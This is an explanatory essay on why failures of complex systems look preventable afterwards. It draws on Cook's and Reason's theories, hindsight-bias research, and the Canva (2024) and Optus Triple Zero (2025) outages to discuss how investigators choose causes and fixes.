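# Why failures of complex systems look preventable afterwards, and how to choose among many possible safety fixes

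## How complex systems fail

Safety science is the study of how accidents arise in technology and organisations, and how people can prevent them. Much of it deals with complex systems, which have many interacting technical, human and organisational parts and fail through combinations of conditions. Examples include nuclear power stations, hospitals, airlines, large websites, and companies that train and sell AI models. After a serious failure, investigators can nearly always name several cheap changes that would have prevented it. But before the failure, the system had plenty of other flaws, many of them also cheap to fix, and nobody had the time or money to deal with them all. Choosing which to fix in advance is hard, and it starts with understanding how these systems fail.

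### Flaws, defences and accident paths

A *latent flaw* is a defect that is present while a system runs normally and does no harm until it combines with others. The term follows the psychologist James Reason. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) described decisions and actions whose harm can take a long time to appear, and compared them to "resident pathogens", the germs that a body carries without falling ill until some outside stress occurs.

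A *defence* is anything that stops a fault from becoming harm, such as a backup, an alarm, a rule or an attentive nurse. An *accident path* is a set of flaws and events that together are enough to cause a particular failure. Engineers often work with sets that have no unnecessary members, because removing any one member then stops that path from causing the failure. A *fix* is any change meant to make a failure less likely or less harmful.

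The capsize of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* off Zeebrugge in 1987 is an example of such a path. In Reason's account, an overworked and short-handed crew, under pressure from managers to keep to a tight schedule, left harbour with the bow doors open. An unusually high tide and a dock that did not suit the ship had also left it sitting nose-down in the water. Neither a high tide nor a tight schedule sinks a ferry on its own, but both contributed that evening.

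An *incident* is an unwanted event that people examine afterwards, whether or not it did serious harm. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. *Investigating accidents and incidents* (2004), a workbook from the British regulator HSE, uses "incident" only for cases in which nobody got hurt, while the international standard ISO 45001 also includes injuries, according to the workplace-safety encyclopedia OSHwiki. The wider sense is more useful here because, as HSE tells employers, pure luck often decides whether dangerous conditions lead to an accident or a near miss, and both are equally worth investigating.

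### Cook's account

The best-known short account of how such systems fail is Richard Cook's *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), which makes eighteen numbered points. Cook, an anaesthetist and safety researcher then at the University of Chicago, first wrote it as an internal laboratory note and never published it in a journal. He was writing about patient safety, but people in quite different trades recognised their own work in it. A post on Kitchen Soap, a blog about running large websites, urged everyone in that business to read it.

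The argument is roughly that where failure is costly, people build defences over the years, such as backup equipment, training, procedures and certification. These stop most faults, and operators usually catch those that get past the equipment. So a catastrophe almost always requires several small faults, each harmless alone, to combine.

A system can therefore carry many faults and keep running. Cook makes the stronger claim that complex systems cannot run without faults, and so always "run as broken systems". Operators treat each fault as minor because, by itself, it is. Removing them all would cost too much, and it is hard to see beforehand how a given fault might contribute to an accident. The faults also keep changing as people introduce new technology, reorganise the work and make repairs.

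A system can be dangerous even when an engineer would be right to call each of its flaws minor. Suppose a system has fifty latent flaws, each triggered on one day in a hundred, independently of the others, and a disaster requires three of them on the same day. The chance that any particular three coincide is one in a million per day. But fifty flaws make 19,600 possible combinations of three. If one in a hundred of those can cause a disaster, there are 196 ways to fail, and the operators should expect a disaster about every fourteen years.

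Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) similarly write in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a risk-analysis guide for NASA, that combinations of likely, nearly harmless events are often more dangerous than single rare, grave events.

Cook gives no figures to support this picture, but Reason cites some. The American nuclear industry's own institute analysed 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984 and found 387 causes, a bit over two per event. Operators had initiated only about 8% of these. Most of the rest came from maintenance or from decisions by managers, which fits the idea of dormant flaws. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the number of causes found depends partly on how long investigators keep looking.

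Reason called the pathogen comparison "far from being a workable theory" and thought it would fail if people could only recognise latent flaws after an accident. A good test of any real case is therefore whether people could have recognised its latent flaws beforehand, and the next case partly passes.

### The Canva outage of November 2024

Canva makes an online editor for presentations, documents and social media posts. On 12 November 2024 its website went down for most of an hour. On 20 December the company published its own account, *Canva incident report* (Humphreys, 2024), by its chief technology officer, Brendan Humphreys. It was the first incident report Canva had made public.

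Canva's editor runs in the user's browser. Canva releases a new version several times a day, each with over a hundred new files. Browsers fetch these files through Cloudflare, a company that keeps copies of its customers' files in data centres around the world. If the nearest data centre lacks a file, Cloudflare passes the request up a chain that ends at Canva's own storage. Once the browser has the files, every request from the editor to the rest of Canva's systems goes through Canva's API gateway.

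At 8:47 UTC, Canva released a new version of its editor. The software engineer Lorin Hochstein stresses in *The Canva outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2024), a close reading of Canva's report, that nothing was wrong with the new version. The problem was in how its files were delivered.

Traffic between Cloudflare's data centres in Singapore and Ashburn, Virginia, normally runs over private lines. An out-of-date rule in Cloudflare's traffic management sent some of it over the public internet instead, on a route that at its worst lost about two thirds of the data packets. Simon Newton, Canva's head of platforms, said in an interview on The VOID's *Canva and the Thundering Herd*, a podcast about software incidents, that such network faults happen all the time and that Cloudflare's software normally detects them and routes traffic around them. This time the same rule blocked the alternative routes,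 so one latent flaw both exposed the traffic to the fault and disabled the usual defence against it. Canva could not see that stretch of network and learned about the rule a day or two later.

As a result, one file took twenty minutes to arrive. It happened to be the file for the object panel, the part of the editor where people work with their content, and the editor was frozen without it. When many people request the same file, Cloudflare sensibly fetches it once and answers them all from that fetch. Nobody notices the wait when a fetch takes a few milliseconds, but during this one, Humphreys reports, more than 270,000 requests piled up, mostly from Southeast Asia.

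Canva had an automatic check that aborts a release when errors go up. But a request that is still waiting has not failed, so the waiting requests produced no errors and the check did not abort the release. The calculation above does not hold here because the flaws were not independent. The same slow transfer made requests pile up and hid them from the check, so the chance of both happening together was much higher than the product of their two small probabilities.

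People nearly caught the problem. About ten minutes after the release, the engineers on call for search got an alert that search traffic had dropped by around 20%. At first they thought only search was affected. By the time other teams reported that their traffic was down too, the file had arrived.

At 9:07, all the waiting requests finished at once, and the browsers that had sent them loaded the panel and called the gateway together. The gateway received 1.5 million requests a second, about three times its usual peak.

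The gateway was also weaker than it should have been, because Canva's engineers had earlier changed the code that records how the company's software is performing. The new code accidentally re-registered certain measurements every time it recorded a value, and each registration required a lock that only one thread of the program can hold at a time. The gateway serves many requests on each thread, so a thread waiting for a lock holds up all of its requests. Under the extra load, this waiting significantly cut the number of requests each copy of the gateway could handle. Measurement code is meant to help engineers keep a system healthy, so this is a good example of another of Cook's points, that the things people add to make a system safer also bring in new flaws.

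Then the automatic systems made it worse. A load balancer, which shares out requests among the copies of the gateway, responded to slow replies by opening new connections to copies that were already overloaded, which used up more of their memory. The operating system, Linux, kills programs when memory runs out, and within two minutes it had killed every running copy. Another system started replacements, but the flood hit each one as soon as it was ready, and Linux killed those too. The tools were all behaving normally. They suit a situation in which a few copies are in trouble and the others have spare capacity, and Hochstein points out on Surfing Complexity that nobody had designed them for anything else.

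So the engineers had to improvise. They raised the number of gateway copies by hand, which didn't help. At 9:29 they used Cloudflare's firewall to block all traffic to the site, and visitors saw a page with only the words "temp block" on it. Canva posted its first public notice in the same minute. With the traffic blocked, new copies of the gateway could start without being overloaded. The engineers then let users back in gradually, Australians first, and by 10:04 the site was taking its full traffic again. Hochstein suspects that they had never used the firewall this way before.

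Cook's account fits most of this very well. On its own, the stale rule would have slowed loading for some users in Asia. The measurement fault had reduced the gateway's spare capacity, but the gateway had not needed the lost capacity until that morning. Cook also holds that each fault in a catastrophe is necessary for it, which is harder to confirm for the measurement fault. A load three times the usual peak might have brought down a healthy gateway too. Newton, who is well placed to judge, thinks things would have gone very differently with the fault repaired, but Humphreys gives no figure for the lost capacity.

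### The patch in the release queue

Canva knew about the measurement fault, though it could not see the stale rule. Its metrics team had found the fault, written a patch and merged it into the code before the outage. This partly answers Reason's worry, because people identified a latent flaw without needing an accident to reveal it.

The patch entered the release process on the day of the outage. Canva releases most of the software behind its website daily, and Newton estimates that the repaired gateway would have gone live about twelve hours later. Canva could have sped up the release but didn't because, according to Humphreys, it had underestimated the impact of the bug.

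It is easy to argue that this was a mistake. The gateway is the one component that every request passes through, so a fault that reduces its capacity leaves the whole site less able to handle a surge from any cause. The patch was ready, and hurrying it would probably have taken someone a few hours.

But the fault had not taken the site down before that morning, and it may have been recent. During the outage an engineer compared the gateway's behaviour with a profile he remembered taking about two weeks earlier, when threads had not been queuing for locks. Nobody had a reason to expect three times the usual peak that morning. Rushing a fix is also risky, because a hurried change to the gateway can take down the whole site. And a company that rushed out a patch for every fault that seemed this size would be making emergency releases all the time instead of daily ones.

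Newton says that nobody at Canva blamed anyone. This fits Cook's view that every action by the people who run such systems is a gamble, including the ones that succeed. Ordinarily, a merged patch goes out with the next release without incident, and nobody reviews the decision to wait. This decision was reviewed because the site went down before the patch was released. Everyone who looks at the queue now knows which patch to look for, and that knowledge distorts their judgement through hindsight bias. Was leaving the fix in the queue a mistake, and how could anyone at Canva have known beforehand?

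## Why a failure looks foreseeable once it has happened

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an event as more likely or foreseeable after learning that it happened. This bias is a reason to distrust the feeling that Canva should obviously have hurried its patch. In their research review *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) counted more than 800 scholarly papers that discuss it.

The bias has three parts, and people looking back at the Canva outage could show any of them. The first is memory distortion, misremembering one's earlier estimate. An engineer who had thought the measurement fault minor might recall worrying about it. The second is a sense of inevitability, the belief that a gateway with that fault was bound to go down. The third is a sense of foreseeability, the belief that one saw the outage coming. These don't always go together. Someone might think that the stale Cloudflare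 rule made trouble inevitable, but that nobody at Canva could have foreseen it because nobody there could see the rule.

Roese and Vohs trace the bias partly to ordinary memory. When people learn an outcome, they connect it to what they already know, and facts that fit it become easier to recall than facts that don't. People also look for a causal story, and the better the story, the greater the bias. An incident report is a causal story, and Humphreys's report on the Canva outage is a good one, so readers can easily finish it feeling that each step had to follow from the last.

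A *counterfactual* is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. According to Roese and Vohs, simply imagining a different outcome often weakens the bias, by reminding people that things could have gone another way. But a counterfactual that picks out one earlier action, such as "if Canva had released the patch sooner, the site would have stayed up", also gives a satisfying explanation of the outcome, which tends to make the bias worse.

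### Fischhoff's experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the founding experiments on hindsight in 1975, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (reprinted as Fischhoff, 2003). He gave students a roughly 150-word description of an event they were unlikely to know about, along with four possible outcomes. One passage described the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and the terrain suited their raids, while the older British commanders were used to fighting on the plains. The other passages covered a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two patients in psychotherapy.

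Fischhoff randomly divided the students into five groups. One group read only the passage. The other four read the same passage with an extra sentence at the end, which reported one of the four outcomes as what had really happened. Each of these groups got a different outcome, so three of the four read something false. Then everyone estimated how probable each outcome had been, in the light of the passage. For one set of students who read about the Gurkhas, the average answers were:

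| Outcome | Students told no outcome | Students told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The middle column adds up to about 100%, as it should, but the right-hand column adds up to about 171%, even though all the groups had read the same facts about the war. The students found support in the passage for whichever ending they got.

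Fischhoff made 24 comparisons like these across all the passages, and in every one the students who had read that an outcome happened thought it more probable than those who didn't know the ending. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points, and the odds roughly doubled. The less likely an outcome had seemed to students who didn't know the ending, the more a report of it raised the odds. This is a problem for anyone reviewing accidents, which mostly seemed unlikely beforehand. But only about 2% of the students who knew an outcome said it had been certain, so the bias usually doesn't make an outcome seem inevitable.

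The students also rated, on a seven-point scale, how much each fact in the passage mattered. One fact was that the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. In a group that read about the Gurkhas in Hebrew, students who did not know the outcome rated this fact 4.28 on average, compared with 5.78 for those who thought the British had won and 4.11 for those who thought the Gurkhas had won. So knowing the outcome changes which facts seem important. Similarly, the gateway patch was one item in Canva's release queue until the outage made it look like a warning.

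Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, saw something similar among doctors in England and Wales. They gave discussion groups a real psychiatric case and, halfway through, told each group one of three endings: a suicide, a homicide or no harm. Doctors told of the homicide went back to the parts of a letter that mentioned risk to others, which they had paid less attention to before. The results are preliminary and come from only ten people.

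Fischhoff's first experiment could not rule out that the students had learned something about the Gurkhas from the news that they won, and were right to change their estimates. So in a second experiment he told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known it. On average they still rated that outcome 9.2 points higher than students who really didn't know. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Those who knew the outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not. Asking people to ignore the outcome had barely reduced the effect. The third experiment is closest to a reviewer's task, because a reviewer has to work out how the situation looked to somebody else.

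### How large is the bias?

Meta-analyses have statistically combined the results of the many later experiments. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and giving it a higher estimate. This is a small effect, in which knowing the outcome accounts for about 3% of the variation in people's answers. They calculated that the bias might change no one's decisions or, at most, those of 7% to 27% of people, depending on the task.

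Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers ordinarily spread. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65% of those who don't, compared with 50% if there were no bias. This result nearly agrees with the earlier meta-analysis, whose correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations when the groups are of equal size.

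The effect is probably smaller than average for accidents. Both teams found an unusually large bias for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real events and case histories, and smaller effects for good or bad outcomes than for neutral ones.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have given mixed results. Chen and colleagues repeated his second experiment very closely with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 (*Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, 2021). Seda and colleagues repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil (*Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, 2025). They found no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and people who did not, and an effect of only 0.12 when they combined all their comparisons.

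The academic network FORRT's online record of replications lists two failures and one success for *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. One of the failures is the Brazilian study. The other, Pinto (2024), also looked at symptoms of depression. The one sentence FORRT quotes from it closely matches a sentence in Seda and colleagues' abstract, so the two may describe the same data and should not be counted as independent failures.

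The Brazilian result deserves some weight, but it's hard to interpret. Seda and colleagues report a combined effect of 0.12, with a confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.37. An interval that excludes zero is hard to reconcile with a failed replication, and 0.12 is far from its middle, so one of the figures may be a misprint. The study was also smaller. If Seda and colleagues split their participants five ways, as Fischhoff's design requires, each group had about 86 people. Groups that size would nearly always detect an effect of 0.60, but would miss one of 0.39 about a quarter of the time. On the whole, the evidence suggests a real but modest bias that varies a lot with the material and the people.

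Learning an outcome can even make it seem less foreseeable. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* (Groß and Bayen, 2021), 91 people listened to 16 everyday stories and imagined themselves in them. They first heard each story without its ending and rated, from 0 to 100, how foreseeable and how inevitable the ending was. Ten to fifteen minutes later they heard the story again with a good or bad ending, and rated it again. Their foreseeability ratings fell by 12.6 points and their inevitability ratings by 8.5. Yet their memory was biased in the usual direction, because they remembered their earlier expectations as 7.2 points closer to the actual ending than they had been.

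Groß and Bayen offer two explanations. People may protect themselves from blame by thinking that they couldn't have seen a bad ending coming, or the participants may just have been optimists, since most had expected the stories to turn out well. Unlike an incident report, the stories also didn't explain why they ended as they did, so the participants had no causal account to make the ending look inevitable.

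Under the self-protective explanation, people involved in a failure and people reviewing it may be biased in opposite directions. Roese and Vohs propose that people who feel in control tend to say afterwards that they could not have seen the result coming, while bystanders tend to say they knew it would happen. If so, an engineer who left a patch in the queue and a manager who later asks about it could both sincerely misjudge how foreseeable the failure was.

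### Judging whether someone should have paid for a precaution

Unlike these experiments, Kamin and Rachlinski's *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995) examined whether anyone should have done something about the outcome. It used a standard that American courts apply to negligence. Roughly, a person is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the *expected loss* it would have prevented, which is the probability of the accident multiplied by the harm it would do. A court should use the probability as it appeared before the accident.

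Seventy-six Stanford students listened to about half an hour of recorded testimony. One group of 25 acted as members of a city planning committee in Duluth. The city had built a drawbridge, and the committee had to decide whether to pay an operator to watch it through the winter, when no boats used the river. If ice or debris got stuck under it, the operator could raise the bridge and prevent a flood. An operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do about $1,000,000 of damage, so hiring one was worthwhile only if the chance of a preventable flood was above 10% a year.

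The other 51 students acted as jurors and heard nearly the same testimony. In their version, the city had decided against an operator, a barge had lodged under the bridge in its first winter, and the river had flooded a bakery, whose owner sued. The judge told them to use the probability as it stood when the city made its decision.

On the committee, 24% of the students voted to hire the operator, while 56.9% of the jurors found that the city should have done so. With groups this small, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 54 percentage points, and the larger values in that range are hard to reconcile with the modest effects in the meta-analyses. The jurors were also judging blame in a trial while the committee was making a plan, which may explain some of the difference.

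The experiment can't settle which group was right, because it would have produced the same gap either way. One witness testified that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years, or about 8%, and had never risen as high as the new bridge. A flood would also have required something to block the water. On that record the chance looks lower than 10%, and the committee had the better case. But another witness remembered boats breaking loose four or five times in 40 winters, and nobody had any experience of the river with this bridge on it. Kamin and Rachlinski also allow that people may underrate dangers that have not happened yet, in which case the jurors might have been closer to the truth.

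*Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time. It's easy to confuse with hindsight bias. Suppose two drivers park on the same slope without using the handbrake, and one of the cars rolls away and hits someone. A person with hindsight bias overestimates how likely the car was to roll. A person with outcome bias may agree that both drivers took the same risk, but still think the one whose car rolled behaved worse.

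Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, tested outcome bias in reviews of hospital incidents. Their 212 participants, whom they found through social media, included 100 members of the public, 71 healthcare staff and 41 experts in patient safety. Each participant read about three fictional incidents based on real ones: a fall, an X-ray case and a wrong dose. Each incident came with the findings of an investigation. The events and the findings stayed the same from one participant to the next, but Lea and colleagues changed what happened to the patient. Every participant read one incident that did little or no harm, one that did severe harm and one in which the patient died. They then gave ratings from 1 to 5, which averaged as follows:

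| Rating | No or low harm | Severe harm | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| How responsible the staff were | 2.99 | 3.16 | 3.25 |
| How avoidable the incident was | 4.02 | 3.98 | 3.98 |
| How important it was to investigate | 4.09 | 4.48 | 4.73 |

The participants held staff more responsible when the patient died, although the staff had done the same things. They were also more willing to punish. Each participant could choose up to five recommendations from a list of eight, two of which were punitive. About 19% chose a punitive one when the patient came to little or no harm, and 29% did when the patient died. Among the 41 experts, the number rose from 6 to 10. The total number of recommendations hardly changed, at about four per incident.

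The effect on responsibility is small, about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Who was judging mattered more. The public rated the staff's responsibility at 3.67 on average, while experts with a clinical background rated it at 2.82. Lea and colleagues argue that small effects could add up, because a single investigation involves many judgements and England has 2 to 3 million reported incidents. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The study also looked only at individuals, while real investigators often work in teams.

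The avoidability ratings matter more for choosing among fixes. Lea and colleagues had expected them to rise with the harm, but people rated the incidents at about 4 out of 5 whether the patient was unharmed or died. So people seem to call nearly any incident avoidable once they have read an explanation of it. If so, that judgment can't help anyone pick out the flaws that deserved attention beforehand, because a reviewer would make the same judgment about flaws that led to little harm.

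Lea and colleagues suggest that hindsight bias may explain the high ratings. They did not test this directly, which would have required a group that judged the same wards and staff without knowing that anything had gone wrong. A simpler explanation is that the incidents really were avoidable. Each came with a list of contributing factors, and changing one of them might well have prevented it. Even so, the ratings would not be a good guide to what people should have fixed, because an incident can be avoidable in this sense even when nobody had a good reason to act on any of its causes in advance.

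The ratings also cast some doubt on how people decide what to investigate. The three versions of each incident offered the same lessons, and participants found them equally avoidable, but they thought it much more important to investigate the versions in which someone died.

### Learning from an outcome

People ought to learn from accidents, so it can't always be a mistake to think differently after one. Fischhoff uses an example to separate learning from hindsight bias. Suppose a judge knows of four earlier wars just like the one between the British and the Gurkhas, and the Gurkhas won two of them. Before the fifth war, the judge should give the Gurkhas a 50% chance. If they win it, they have won three out of five, and the judge could learn from this and, by simple counting, give them 60% in a sixth. But it would be a mistake for the judge to claim that 60% had been the right figure for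 the fifth war, or to blame someone who had said 50%.

A single event such as a real war has no series of identical cases to count, so Fischhoff's second and third experiments are stronger evidence than his first. Students in them had to estimate what they or others would have thought without knowing the outcome, and the right answer to that question doesn't depend on the outcome. Roese and Vohs apply the distinction by advising people to use what an outcome taught them in current and future decisions, but to leave it out when judging those who had to decide without it.

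After the outage, Canva's engineers could therefore sensibly treat faults in the gateway as more urgent, though how much more is harder to say. It does not follow that the engineers who left the patch in the queue had judged badly. Humphreys wrote that Canva had underestimated the impact of the fault, but he wrote it after the outage. The team may have misread evidence it had, or Humphreys, like Fischhoff's students, may have overestimated how foreseeable the outcome was because he already knew it.

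The bias can also stop people from learning. In 1972, just before President Nixon travelled to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and his colleague Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events on the trips, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the researchers asked the same people to recall their estimates. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. Many events they had rated as very unlikely did happen, but they remembered rating almost none of them that way. People who don't remember being surprised have little reason to look for mistakes in their earlier understanding of the world.

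### What reduces the bias

Warning people about hindsight bias does not seem to work. Fischhoff concluded in his review *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) that warnings have no discernible effect. Kamin and Rachlinski had tried a slightly stronger warning. The judge told half of their jurors that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways events might have gone differently. Of these jurors, 56.0% found the city liable, compared with 57.7% of the others.

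There is some evidence the other way. Weber, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, had psychology students and forensic professionals rate the risk that a man who had killed his mother would offend again after his release. Some read that he had later committed a violent offence. Others read this too, with an instruction to ignore it because nobody could have known it at the time. The instruction worked for the students. The professionals showed no significant bias in the first place, but each group had only 13 to 22 people, too few to rule out a moderate bias. According to Roese and Vohs, Guilbault and colleagues found that expertise made no difference to hindsight bias.

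Considering other outcomes has worked better, and Roese and Vohs call it consistently effective. In one experiment they describe, physicians read about a patient's symptoms, thought about several possible diagnoses and then learned which was correct. Some first had to give a reason why each diagnosis might be true. Their hindsight bias was smaller but did not disappear. This may explain why the judge's instruction failed, since the jurors only had to imagine other outcomes, not write down reasons for them.

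Guilbault and colleagues' meta-analysis is less encouraging, because studies that tried to reduce hindsight bias did not find smaller effects. But it grouped all such attempts together. Kamin and Rachlinski list several methods that had failed, such as urging people to try harder and paying them for unbiased answers, so a poor average could hide a method that works.

The method can also backfire. People asked to think of ten ways things might have gone differently find it hard, and they take the difficulty as a sign that the real outcome was always likely. Roese and Vohs therefore recommend at most two or three alternatives. Someone reviewing the Canva outage might write that the slow file could easily have been one that nobody was waiting for, or that the engineers on call might have found the cause while the requests were still piling up. In either case, the patch would probably have gone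 out the next morning and nobody would have remembered the delay.

Another common suggestion is to write forecasts down beforehand, which helps only if people go back and read them. The people in the Nixon study had put their estimates on record and still misremembered them. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (2026), 399 participants stated how confident they were before a task and later remembered their confidence as closer to their actual performance than it had been. Training them to judge their own abilities made no difference. Rereading a forecast saves people from reconstructing what they thought, but neither study tested whether it makes them fairer judges of the decision behind the forecast.

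If Canva's engineers had written next to the patch how much they thought the fault was reducing the gateway's capacity, and how likely this was to matter within a day, a reviewer could have asked whether those estimates were reasonable given that week's traffic figures. But people can only write forecasts about flaws they know of, so nobody at Canva could have written one about the stale rule.

The surest remedy is to keep the outcome from the people who judge the decision. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal to split trials, so that jurors would learn what happened only after deciding whether the defendant had been careless. They doubt that it is practical, partly because jurors in a negligence case can guess that there was an accident.

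A company could do this more easily than a court. Canva could have shown its release queue from the morning of 12 November to experienced engineers elsewhere who had not heard about the outage, and asked which patches, if any, they would have rushed out. Leaving the gateway patch in the queue was probably a mistake if most of them had picked it, and probably not if they had picked other patches or none. The engineers might still have guessed that something had gone wrong, and they might have underrated dangers that hadn't happened yet, as people in Canva's position may also have done. But they would have seen the whole queue without knowing which patch to look for.

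## How an investigation arrives at a cause

Investigators almost always know the outcome, because an investigation starts after something has gone wrong. They begin with the failure and work backwards. They choose which events to include, ask what led to each one, decide where to stop, name some of their findings as causes, and recommend fixes. Each step takes judgement, so competent investigators can find different causes for the same failure.

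### The Optus outage of September 2025

On 18 September 2025, many customers of the Australian phone company Optus could not reach 000, the country's emergency number. The fault lasted almost 14 hours and affected three states and the Northern Territory. About 75% of the more than 600 emergency calls made through the affected part of the network failed, according to Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage*. News outlets first linked the outage to four deaths and later to two.

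Optus pays Nokia to do operations work on its network. Nokia's engineers were upgrading the software on eighteen firewalls, which filter network traffic, and the first fifteen upgrades went well. Before the sixteenth, an engineer isolated the firewall so that it would carry no traffic during the work. Ordinary calls automatically took another route, but emergency calls did not, and nobody had diverted them.

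Optus's board commissioned a review from Kerry Schott, a former head of Sydney Water. Her report, published that December, lists ten mistakes, which Lorin Hochstein goes through in Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025). The plan for the work did not clearly include diverting traffic. Nokia's engineers chose a procedure from 2022 that left this step out, and three reviewers missed the omission. Someone had classified the firewall as low risk and the upgrade as having no impact. Alerts went off at both companies, and Nokia's engineers assumed the upgrade had caused theirs. The engineers who checked the work afterwards did not notice that more calls were failing. Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which hid a regional failure. Schott concluded that only "a lack of care about a critical service" and a lack of discipline in following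 procedure could explain all this.

### Where the story starts

The cause appears to be an engineer's isolating a firewall without diverting its traffic if the account begins on the day of the upgrade, and a badly written procedure if it begins in 2022.

The story could also begin with an earlier safety fix, and in that version nobody was careless. Schott found that Optus had cut the time its network spends trying to connect an emergency call from 600 seconds to 10. It did this because the regulator was worried about one phone model, the Google Pixel 6A, which could not reconnect to 000 after a failed call. As far as Schott could tell, this setting was the only significant difference between how Optus and other Australian networks handled emergency calls. Optus has since put it back to 600 seconds.

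Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that the choice of events is always partly subjective, because an investigator can always add an earlier one, and that the choice of conditions connecting the events is subjective too. One of her examples is an airliner that hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilots meant to fly towards a beacon called Rozo, which their chart showed as R. They entered R in the flight computer, where R stood for a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the plane turned that way. An investigator could truthfully say that the pilots failed to check their new course, that the chart and the computer used different identifiers for Rozo, that the airline had not warned its pilots about duplicate identifiers, or that the industry had no common standard for such databases. Each explanation suggests a different fix.

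Investigators also bring a model of how accidents happen, often without noticing. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) studied eight investigation manuals. All eight assumed the same broad kind of accident, in which chains of events and weakened defences lead to harm. Investigators tend to find causes that reflect such assumptions. According to an article from IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, people who use investigation methods rarely see the models behind them.

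An investigation's brief also matters. Optus asked its review to examine the causes of the outage, the company's management of emergency calls, its response, and whether it had followed its policies and legal duties, according to The New Daily (2025). Its chief executive, Stephen Rue, was already blaming human error when the company announced the review. A Senate committee was also looking into the outage, but its terms included the limits on customers using other companies' networks in an emergency and the government's own contracts with Optus, according to Parliament of Australia's *Triple Zero service outage* page.

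Schott was asked to examine adherence to policy and found that procedures had not been followed. The committee's brief covered the use of other networks, and it called for the government to make the phone companies share their networks. It also wanted a new public body to replace Telstra, another phone company, in answering 000 calls, according to Information Age's *Triple Zero should be taken out of Telstra's hands* (2026). Both sets of findings could be correct, and the comparison isn't quite fair, because the committee examined eight failures and so had more reason to look beyond Optus.

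### Where the tracing stops

Every event has earlier causes, so an investigator can keep asking why indefinitely. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, pointed out in *Event analysis and the problem of causality* that naming the causes of an accident therefore depends on a practical rule for when to stop. He wrote that people usually stop when they run out of information, when they reach something familiar that seems a reasonable explanation, or when they reach something they know how to fix.

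The Optus review has examples of each. Schott ran out of information at the 2022 procedure. She wrote that Nokia had selected it "for reasons that are unclear". Carelessness is a familiar explanation, and a missing step in a procedure is easy to fix by writing it in.

Rasmussen thought that the choice of stopping rule had ethical and legal implications, which are easiest to see when the search stops at a person. Woods and Cook observe in *Perspectives on Human Error* that the search tends to stop at whoever was closest to the accident and could have acted differently. (David Woods studies how people work with complex technology, and Cook is the anaesthetist whose eighteen points opened this subject.) Someone close to an accident could nearly always have done something else, so this rule gives an answer for almost any failure. The usual response is to remove the people identified, retrain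 the others, tell everyone to try harder, or add rules.

In *The Need to Understand Why Things Go Wrong*, Erik Hollnagel says that people looking for the cause of an accident tend to stop at the first explanation that makes the accident familiar. He thinks comfort is part of the reason, and quotes Nietzsche's remark that "any explanation is better than none".

Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel interviewed 22 Swedish accident investigators for *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010) and learned that many investigations stopped at causes that already had a practical remedy.

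It often makes sense for investigators to stop at a cause they know how to fix, because a company that wants to prevent the next outage has little use for a cause it can't change. But that cause isn't necessarily the most important one. And anyone who counts causes across many reports is partly counting the remedies that were available to the investigators.

### Why an action made sense at the time

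Most of Schott's ten mistakes work as counterfactuals. For example, if the three reviewers had noticed the missing step, the emergency calls would probably have gone through. The fix this implies is to get reviewers to notice missing steps. But the counterfactual doesn't explain why all three missed this one, and until someone finds out, nobody will know how to help future reviewers catch such an error.

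Hochstein gives a simpler example in Surfing Complexity's *The problem with counterfactuals*. An engineer changes some code without writing a test for it, and the change causes an incident. The engineer may have believed that existing tests covered the feature, not known the feature existed, or been rushing to repair something else. A test would have caught the bug in all three cases, but the first calls for a clearer record of what the tests cover, the second for better documentation, and the third for a safer way to make emergency changes.

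Hochstein goes further and writes that counterfactual reasoning is only useful to people with a time machine. I think that's too strong, because anyone who recommends a fix is predicting that it will stop some future failure, usually on the grounds that it would have stopped the last one. Counterfactual reasoning is a fair way to find candidate fixes, as long as nobody mistakes it for an account of why people acted as they did.

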